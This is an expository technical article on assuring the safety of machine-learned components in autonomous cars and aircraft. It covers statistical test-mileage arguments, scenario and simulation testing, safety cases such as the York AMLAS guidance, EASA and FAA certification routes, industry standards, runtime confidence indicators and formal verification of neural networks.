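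The paper's numbers are illustrative and are not tied to accident rates on the road. The factor of a thousand is also a worst case, and it depends on a floor of one in 10^15 that nobody could measure. Even so, developers should record the kind of each failure from the start, since doing so takes little effort. Another calculation in the paper raises a more serious problem for clean records in general. A car can spend a long time in easy conditions, so the monitor's outcomes may come in runs. If they do, the conservative confidence rises at first and then falls back towards zero as the clean record grows, because a very long record without failures begins to look like a long stretch of easy driving.

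### Counting something more common than deaths

Another way to shorten the test is to count more frequent events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes. He estimated from RAND's graph that this would require about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

Skipping the other 274 million miles of testing requires assuming that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. RAND's benchmarks for human drivers include 190 reported crashes for every 1.09 deaths, or about one death per 174 crashes. Bishop expected crashes to stay survivable because cars would still have seat belts and airbags, but these do not protect pedestrians. A car that rarely hits other vehicles but fails to detect pedestrians could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

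ISO 21448 allows a similar step for unwanted braking. Testers use exposure, controllability and severity, the three factors behind an ASIL, to estimate how often a false alarm injures someone. If one false alarm in 100 does, the acceptable rate of false alarms is 100 times the acceptable rate of injuries, and the test is 100 times shorter. Betschinske and colleagues caution that these probabilities can depend on the system, since a car that controls its own speed and position affects which situations it gets into.

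Redundancy can reduce the required testing even further. If two channels fail independently and harm requires both to fail in the same mile, a limit of one harmful failure in 100 million miles becomes a limit of one failure in 10,000 miles for each channel. Testers could check that in about 37,000 miles per channel. This reduction depends on the channels failing independently, which two learned detectors may not do.

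Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian methods, simulation and scenario tests. In their judgement, every one had a gap or a serious weakness, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, a supplier to carmakers, funded the work and employed two of the authors, but a supplier would presumably have preferred a finding that shorter tests were enough.

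The group also quotes a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. The formula would require much more, because at Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. The suggested amount appears to reflect what companies can manage.

### Choosing the scenarios

In scenario-based testing, engineers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. They list types of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, then vary the speeds and distances within each type and run the cases in simulation, on a track or on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write that the industry favours this over accumulating miles, which is costly and risky.

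To turn the results into an overall failure rate, the tester multiplies the failure rate for each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in real driving, then adds the products. Suppose a car fails 2 percent of cut-in tests and 10 percent of tests with a pedestrian on an unlit road. If one encounter in 1,000 is a cut-in and one in 100,000 is an unlit pedestrian, the car fails in about 2 encounters per 100,000. In a town where unlit pedestrians are as common as cut-ins, the same car would fail in 12 encounters per 100,000.

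Replacing the missing miles this way requires a complete list of scenarios and the frequency of each. Nobody has such a list, and the frequencies change with new roads and roadworks. Testers often measure coverage, the share of listed scenarios they have tried. They can't estimate the remaining risk from full coverage unless they also know the frequencies.

Zhao and colleagues show that whether scenario tests find faults better than random driving depends on where the faults are, though many engineers assume scenario tests are better. Suppose a team divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 scenario types, and the car has a fault in only one of them. The team tests that type 100 times. In 10,000 random encounters on the road, the car would meet it about once if it makes up one in 10,000 real encounters, and about 1,000 times if it makes up a tenth of them.

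Finding more faults may not make a system much safer. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could fix dozens of these without users noticing a difference. Random driving tends to find the faults that people will encounter.

### Simulated miles

Developers can simulate as many miles of driving as they want. By 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 36 times the 275 million miles from the formula. Counting simulated miles toward that total assumes that the car fails in the simulator as often as it would on the road.

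Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of how to check whether simulated and road results agree. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25 percent. The tester wants to be 95 percent sure that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives a confidence of 83 percent. Another 2,000 simulated scenarios raise it to 91 percent. The developers then improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, a rate of 2.9 percent, and just meets the 95 percent requirement. In 50,000 further runs, they obtain a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent.

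That last range is narrower than the road evidence justifies. The check allowed the simulator's rate to differ from the road rate by 2 points, when the rate was about 3, so the true road rate could be well outside the range. The developers also improved the simulator until it agreed with the same 500 road scenarios, so that agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on new scenarios would be.

A bigger difficulty is that the example uses near misses. With deaths, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly produce none, and a simulator that could never produce a death would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can pass a check against a small sample of rare events if both miss the same events. They conclude that confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and development, but leave the method for combining such evidence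 to future work.

### Oversampling rare events

Even in a simulator, most miles are uneventful, so researchers make dangerous events more common and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one real trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 5 percent of cut-ins. A million ordinary simulated trips would include about 100 cut-ins and five crashes. If the simulator instead puts a cut-in into every tenth trip, 1,000 trips are enough for the same five crashes. Cut-ins are then 1,000 times as common as in real driving, so each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is still five crashes per million trips.

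Making dangerous events more common in simulation removes the need for most of the simulated miles, but the tester must know how often those events happen on real roads. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the tester believes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be half what it should be, and running more trips will not correct it. The tester must also know which events to make more common. If the car has trouble with something nobody thought dangerous, the simulator will produce it no more often than before, and a short run will probably miss it.

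### The University of Michigan's test

Researchers at the University of Michigan have combined these methods in a test that an outside body could run on a driverless car without knowing how the car works. Liu, Yan and colleagues described a first version in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues set out a revised method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026).

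The first half resembles a driving licence test. The 2025 version has 14 scenarios, which cover 71.5 percent of the crash types seen in urban driving. For cut-ins, the team extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. It sampled the harder cases more densely and left out the trivial and impossible ones. The car runs each case three times and fails the scenario if it collides even once.

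In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. In one of those failures, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres away at the start, which the team classed as low risk, but the car braked too late and too gently.

The 2026 version attaches a confidence level to a pass. It assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass a neighbourhood of similar cases, with slightly different speeds and distances, and that this neighbourhood is smaller for harder cases. When the neighbourhoods of the passed cases cover the whole scenario, the tester can certify the car for that scenario. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability that a passed case has no failures in its neighbourhood to 1, so the confidence depends as much on that choice as on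 how the car drove.

The team's own 2025 results give a reason to doubt the assumption. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout only when another vehicle entered in one particular position relative to it. The team noted that scenario tests would have had trouble finding this problem. It turned up in the second half of the assessment, where the car drives whole laps among simulated traffic. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

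The second half of the test estimates a crash rate by including dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, the open-source driving system Autoware had an estimated rate of one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers in Michigan, who crash once every 333,000 miles.

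The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the 2026 paper describes adjusting the rates of simulated human errors until the pattern of crashes matches real statistics. If the team built the 2025 traffic in a similar way, the match shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to an unfamiliar driverless car.

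The simulator also uses a model of a human driver to identify which moments are dangerous for the car under test, but a driverless car may struggle where a person would not. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

These weaknesses hardly matter for Autoware, since no plausible error in the traffic model is large enough to explain a thousandfold gap. They would matter for a car close to the human rate, where a twofold error could change the conclusion. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results from the revised test, again with an open-source system.

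The 2025 team also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on the track, to show that the method works with a commercial car. The car passed all ten cases, five with a turning vehicle and five with a pedestrian, which were played by dummies on robotic platforms. If the ten had been random draws from all such cases, they would show only that the car fails fewer than 26 percent of them, with 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 passes in a row.

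## Safety cases and the new rules for developing learned components

If no feasible amount of driving or flying can prove a learned component safe, its developer can instead offer documents that record the development process and argue that a component made this way is safe enough. Authorities have long approved ordinary software on this kind of evidence. Since about 2020, researchers, standards bodies and regulators have been working out what the process should be for components trained on data.

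### From a pedestrian crossing to a set of images

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method developed at the University of York. Its six stages run alongside development: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument template with their own claims and evidence. The completed templates together form a safety case for the component. Like the French working group, the York team concentrated on supervised learning that finishes before release.

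Scoping begins with the developers deciding which safety requirements from the ordinary hazard analysis the learned component has to meet. In the York example, a car's object detector must identify people on or near a pedestrian crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement would be the same for any technology, but it depends on the rest of the car, because a second, conventional way of sensing people would let the developers ask less of the detector. A person who checks the output can also reduce what the component must achieve, but the developers have to allow for people trusting a machine too readily.

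The second stage turns this requirement into properties that testers can measure on a model, and the third turns those properties into requirements for the data. The table shows both stages for the car example.

| Level | Example from the York guidance |
|---|---|
| Component | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres |
| Model | Draw no box more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian |
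| Performance | Place the feature within 5 pixels of its true position; identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness | Perform as required across the defined range of lighting; identify a person in any pose |
| Data, relevance | Use images taken from a camera position like the one on the car |
| Data, completeness | Include all times of day, with sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns |
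| Data, accuracy | Record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body nearest the road |

The York team offers these requirements as illustrations, and they show how easily a precise requirement can miss its purpose. A detector that draws no boxes never draws one that is too large, so it meets the requirement for the model. Accuracy usually means the share of all images answered correctly, so if only 5 percent of the test images contain a person, a detector that always reports an empty crossing scores 0.95 and passes.

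The two tolerances are also poorly matched. If an object one metre wide covers 20 pixels at 50 metres, a person half a metre wide covers 10. The box around that person can then be at most one pixel too wide, but its position can be off by 5 pixels, which is 25 centimetres or half the person's width. The example doesn't link either tolerance to the chance of hitting someone.

Hawkins and colleagues anticipate some of this. They warn against relying on a single measure and require developers to check that the model's requirements preserve the intent of the original requirement. Domain experts can do this by reviewing the documents, or the team can simulate a system that barely meets the model's requirements. The simulation would expose the problem with the boxes if the simulated detector made every kind of mistake the requirements permit.

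The robustness requirement says that a detector must identify people in any pose, including wheelchair users and crouching children. A tester can therefore fail a detector that misses either group, even if its average performance is high, though someone still has to list the poses to test.

### Checking the data

Developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. The York team illustrates the need for balance with a model that the AI company DeepMind developed to predict acute kidney failure. Its reported results were excellent, but 93.6 percent of the patients in its training data were men. A requirement on the balance of the sexes would have exposed the problem before training.

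To check completeness, the team divides each kind of variation into steps and looks for combinations with no data. The York example is a system that reads road signs. It covers 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team might find that it has no picture of a 40 mph sign, half hidden, in light rain, early in the morning. The developers may then collect one or explain in writing why the gap does not matter. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, which means that much of the evidence at this stage consists of explanations.

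Errors in labelling can matter as much as gaps in the data. The York team cites a study of retinal images in which three specialists labelled each image by majority vote, then again by discussing it until they agreed. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

Developing a learned component requires three separate datasets. The developers train and tune models on the first and test the candidates on the second. A verification team assembles the third to find realistic ways to make the model fail, and hides it from the developers. If developers saw a failing image, they could add it to the training data, and the model would then pass on that image but might still fail on others like it. The verification team also looks for combinations that ordinary driving rarely produces, such as fog, rain and ice together with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the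 road.

In the learning stage, the developers choose a type of model, record why they chose it, train several candidates and test them on the second collection. Verification then checks the chosen model against each performance and robustness requirement. In deployment, the team installs the model on the car's computer and tests the two together, because some requirements, such as response time, depend on the hardware. After a failure at any stage, the team may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

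The finished argument has a weak point, because the interviews and reviews from 2021 to 2025 found no accepted way to show that a set of images satisfies a written requirement. In the York method, developers explicitly claim that their data requirements are sufficient to build a model that meets its safety requirements. They support this claim with a written justification, usually based on expert review and statistics. Critics can therefore see which document to challenge, but the justification still depends on judgement.

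### Learning assurance for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar approach called learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare it with American practice in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a workable approval route. EASA defines learning assurance as planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also perform at a specified level, cope with disturbances, and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

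The definition follows the one for development assurance, which aviation uses to deal with design errors in ordinary systems. The process keeps the V-model and adds a second V for learning, forming a W. One of EASA's worked examples, from a project with the company Daedalean, is a system that uses camera images to guide a landing aircraft. The steps for a network that finds the runway in those images would be roughly as follows.

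The engineers start at the top left of the W with requirements for the landing system, from which they derive requirements for the network. They then specify and collect images, train the network, and check it against its requirements, which brings them to the middle peak. On the second descent, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. On the last climb, they test the converted network and then the whole landing system.

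The peak in the middle exists because developers train the network on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then run it on different hardware on board. The onboard version may, for example, store its weights with fewer digits and so give slightly different answers. EASA expects the developer to document every such conversion and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour. If the onboard hardware later changes, the developer must analyse again which checks to repeat.

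EASA also asks for explanations that give engineers and certifiers enough insight into the network to investigate errors, and that let pilots understand its output in time to use it. If nobody can get full insight into the network, EASA expects the developer to add other safety measures. The network must also record data to help the developer monitor it and to help investigators after an accident.

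Aviation grades each part of a system from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, where a failure could kill people. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this limit to scarce operational experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also does not assign a network a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. In cars, learned components already take part in braking and steering decisions that can kill, so cars are ahead of aviation in deployment, though not in assurance.

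### Levels of authority

EASA also sorts systems by how much they do without a person (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. A Level 1 system helps a person take in information or decide. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no real-time human intervention.

Levels 1 to 3 each have two parts, A and B. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, explains that people can override a system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. He adds that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B before 2050.

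The levels measure a system's authority rather than its danger, so a tool that only shows the pilot where the runway is belongs to Level 1, even though a pilot who trusts it in fog could crash. EASA therefore uses the severity of a failure as a separate criterion for deciding how much assurance a system needs. It also warns regulators that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

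Pilots object to the higher levels. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand how they reach their decisions. This second objection does not depend on pilots' interest in protecting their jobs. Applied strictly, the association's test would exclude most large neural networks, including advisory ones. EASA is more permissive, since it accepts partial explanations backed by other safeguards.

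### Two European proposals and the AI Act

None of this is yet binding in detail. EASA published its main guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024 and describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, the agency can apply the objectives to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers had already applied by this route and expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. British regulators have had to do something similar because, according to the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover learned systems.

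On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed the first of two parts of its formal rules, in notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It sets general requirements for trustworthy AI in every branch of aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers would instead retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators, monitor the system for deviations in service, and keep records that investigators can follow.

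A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is meant to fit these general requirements into the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. An aircraft maker could not learn how to do this from the first proposal alone. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by 10 September 2026 EASA had not yet published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first, which closed for comment in March.

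In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments were due by 12 August.

The proposals respond to the EU's AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets requirements for the high-risk ones, including risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU product law (McGinley 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The second date is a year later than the original. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital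 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review.

The Act's requirements apply to aircraft and cars indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under existing aviation and vehicle law. An aircraft maker will therefore have to comply with EASA's version, and the second proposal matters more to it than the date in the Act.

### The American route and one trial application

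The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications, held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the roadmap's seven principles. The FAA wants to use existing aviation rules unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with functions that can do little harm, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as drones and cargo flights. It wants industry to write consensus standards. At first it will approve only "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, and not "learning" AI, which changes in operation. It also cautions against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and build it.

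The FAA works out new requirements in issue papers, where the agency and an applicant settle how to show that a particular product meets the rules. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. An ordinary algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The company chose the function partly because a failure would have minor effects. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

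Collins described the network, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and how the company had collected the data and trained the network. It also supplied test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The agency held the network to the same standard even though it was a small part of a larger program.

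Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as a demonstration that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms, but the case supports a weaker conclusion. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, and the approved document settles only a method of showing compliance. Collins also avoided the hardest problem for learned components, the lack of a specification. The original algorithm gives a correct altitude for any input, so engineers can compare the network with it as often as they like. Engineers have no such algorithm for a pedestrian detector, because if one existed they wouldn't need the network. The trial does show that an authority and a company can agree on what records of training data are acceptable, at least for a tool that does little harm.

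### One standard for both sides of the Atlantic

An aircraft maker can get ordinary software approved by both authorities without doing the work twice, because both accept DO-178C. SAE, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have a joint group writing an equivalent for machine learning, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. The document uses the W-shaped process and treats a model and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs as a single item with its own requirements.

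When Bezzecchi and colleagues described the draft, the group had scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D. Its members had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The group also drew on the French working group's white paper, the York method and UL 4600, so the draft resembles these documents partly because it borrowed from them, and the similarity should not count as independent confirmation that the approach works.

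EASA worries mainly that the draft standard will be finished too late to support EASA's rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how a team develops a model and contains too little about the resulting model. The agency would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA wants to know how closely the model's outputs match the correct ones, what error to expect in use, and how much confidence a statistical measure gives to each output. It also wants to know how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, whether the data cover all valid inputs, and how the model behaves outside its operational design domain. For a pedestrian detector, checking these properties would shift the reviewer's attention from the log of how the team collected its images to the share of people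 the finished network misses at each distance and in each kind of light.

### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, and reviews it after a few years. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the component, specify and check the data, analyse the causes of errors, assemble an assurance argument, and continue to check safety after release. This fills part of the gap that engineers described in interviews Heyn and colleagues published in 2023, when ISO 26262 was still the main reference.

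UL 4600, published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It mainly specifies what the safety case must discuss and largely leaves developers to choose how to build and test the product. For the pedestrian detector, a developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to organise work on the network and UL 4600 to check that the argument for the whole car is complete. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

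UL 4600 also introduced the safety performance indicator, a field measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses a set threshold, the claim is false. For example, a developer who claims that the car rarely brakes hard on a clear road could count how often it brakes hard with no obstacle in the recording and set the limit at one event per 10,000 miles. If the fleet records three events in 10,000 miles, the claim is false, and every conclusion that depends on it needs to be reviewed, even if no one was hurt.

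*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lagging from leading indicators. Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as accidents, system failures and interventions by human drivers. Leading indicators track earlier signs of trouble, such as a rise in the number of images that the network classifies with low confidence. Leading indicators provide data sooner, but they are useful only if the early signs correlate with harm.

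Unlike other performance measures, a safety performance indicator is linked to a claim, and the developer has to name that claim and the limit in advance. With an ordinary measure, such as a detector's average accuracy, a company could track the figure for years without deciding what it would do if it fell.

### A process without a failure rate

A developer can complete and document all 17 activities in the York method without estimating how many pedestrians the car will hit per million miles. Experts or regulators supply the acceptable level of risk, and the method then helps developers decide what to do to the model. Two teams could follow it equally well and produce detectors with very different miss rates. The FAA's complaint about the joint standard is a milder version of the same objection.

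Defenders reply that aviation already accepts this for software. Confidence in a flight control program also comes from development assurance rather than a measured failure rate. Airliners have become extremely safe under this arrangement.

The reply is a defence of process evidence in general, but it relies on the record of conventional software, which is assured by a different process. In that process, a reviewer can find a line of code that no requirement explains, or a requirement that no test covers. Learning assurance has to replace these checks with judgements about data, and if a reviewer accepts a poor judgement, no line of code will reveal the mistake. Learning assurance also has almost no service history. Aviation regulators seem to agree that the comparison has limits, since they accept conventional software at level A after the strictest process but do not yet accept learned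 components at that level after any process.

EASA's objectives require developers to put a quantified limit on the gap between a model's performance in tests and its performance on new inputs. If a runway detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, the formula for failure-free tests gives a miss rate below about 3 in 10,000 images with 95 percent confidence. At one image per second, the detector could still make about one miss an hour. Aviation's limit for failures that significantly reduce safety margins is one in 100,000 flight hours.

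Engineers can narrow that gap by combining several images, adding another sensor or having the pilot check the output. They then need evidence that the other sensor and the pilot do not fail in the same situations as the network. The statistical limit also applies only to images like those in the test, so testing a detector in summer gives no limit for a snow-covered runway. The limit means little without representative data, which is partly why the European and joint documents contain such extensive data requirements.

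A documented process can show that a team looked for known kinds of error, kept the test images away from the developers and recorded its assumptions. Failing to show these things is a good reason to reject a component, but showing them is a weaker reason to accept it, and becomes weaker still as the possible harm grows. The limit to levels C and D is consistent with this. In cars, where missing a pedestrian can kill someone, the process has to be combined with tests and field evidence.

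### Putting a number on an argument

Some researchers accept that a safety case will contain judgement and try to state how much confidence the case deserves. The simplest approach is to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim or its evidence, such as the objection that the test images contain no snow. In this kind of review, a defeater either refutes the claim or leaves it standing, so it can't make a reviewer somewhat less sure. Months of good results in service can raise confidence only through another round of expert review.

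The 2026 method by Herd and colleagues, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, allows for degrees. They use subjective logic, in which an assessor divides one unit of opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the shares are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

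Uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations and shrinks as evidence accumulates, whether that evidence is positive or negative. The team tried this on a network that detects traffic cones, part of a function to help cars through motorway roadworks. In tests before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.0008.

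An uncertainty below one in a thousand is suspiciously small. The formula treats the 2,440 cones as separate pieces of evidence and does not account for whether the test images resemble real roadworks. The researchers therefore add uncertainty by hand to reflect doubts about the quality of the data. This is sensible, but the final figure then includes an estimate nobody measured, like the starting confidence in conservative Bayesian inference.

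They then connect the claim to an indicator. For each image in service, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the network missed. A share above the threshold counts as a violation. The monitor groups the images into windows, such as 100 at a time, and calculates an opinion for each window from the number of images with and without a violation.

If the assessor simply adds the new counts to the old ones, new failures have little effect on the belief. For example, if 50 images in a window of 100 contain violations, adding them to the test results lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.938. The large set of test results outweighs a window in which the detector is plainly failing, even though the most likely explanation is that the test images no longer represent the road.

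Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty. After combining the evidence, their rule moves part of the belief to disbelief, depending on how strongly the window indicates a violation, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. In the same example, moving half the belief would cut it to about 0.47. Windows without violations raise confidence only gradually, so it drops faster than it builds.

The researchers acknowledge that this departs from ordinary Bayesian updating and say they chose it so that the argument responds quickly to danger. The result should be read as a warning signal rather than a probability that the car is safe. It combines different units, because the original evidence counts cones and the field evidence counts images. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when a car spends an hour in the same roadworks.

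The method is also harder to apply in practice, because nobody knows the position of every cone on a real road. The team demonstrated it in a driving simulator, where the program has this information and can count the cones the network missed. On the road, a developer could count cones that the network recognised at 10 metres but should have recognised at 60, or compare the camera with another sensor. But the indicator would not count a cone that no sensor ever recognises, so confidence in the claim would keep rising as the car drove past it.

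## Proofs, experiments and runtime monitors

Documenting the process does not establish how the finished network behaves. Engineers can examine the network itself by proving mathematical facts about it or by testing it on inputs unlike its training data. They can also accept that it will sometimes fail and add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network's decisions during use and triggers a fallback if a check fails.

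### How a solver proves a limit

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. For a neural network, the requirement usually gives a range of inputs and a limit on the output.

A network with two rectified linear units (ReLUs) is enough to show the method. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when it outputs zero. The network takes one number, x. The first unit receives x, the second receives 1 − x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the sum sets the braking force, and the engineers want to prove that it does not exceed 3 for any x between −1 and 2.

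The solver, the program that searches for the proof, starts with the largest value each unit can output. The first unit can reach 2, when x is 2, and the second can reach 2, when x is −1. The sum is therefore at most 4, which is true but too loose to prove the claim, because x cannot be 2 and −1 at once.

The solver then splits the problem according to the state of the first unit. If that unit is active, x lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs at most 2, the second at most 1, and the sum is at most 3. If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, so the first unit outputs zero, the second at most 2, and the sum is at most 2. The two cases cover every x in the range, which proves that the sum never exceeds 3.

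If the engineers had claimed a limit of 1.5, the solver would have kept splitting until it found a counterexample, such as x = 1.8, where the first unit outputs 1.8 and the second outputs zero. Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running it through the network.

The number of cases can double with each added ReLU, as can the number of activation patterns that testers might try to count, so 300 units can have up to about 10^90 cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

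Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the unit's input and its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when the repairs fail. In their experiments, the solver could ignore many of the units.

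### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried the solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four instructions to turn.

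The team proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and that a network never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write these requirements down because the inputs are physical quantities, so "far away" can be defined as a range of distances.

These networks became a standard test for later tools, with 186 cases that each pair one network with one requirement. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per case. The tools proved the requirement in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is an input for which the prototype breaks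 its requirement, so its engineers would have to repair the network or show that the requirement was too strict.

### What the tools handled in 2026

The competition's organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds and case splits much as in the two-unit example, but uses tighter bounds and runs on a graphics processor.

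| Network | Weights | Range of inputs in each claim | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft speeds, courses and positions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mostly shifts in sensor readings of 5 to 40 percent | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Any change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
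| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in every pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny movements of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

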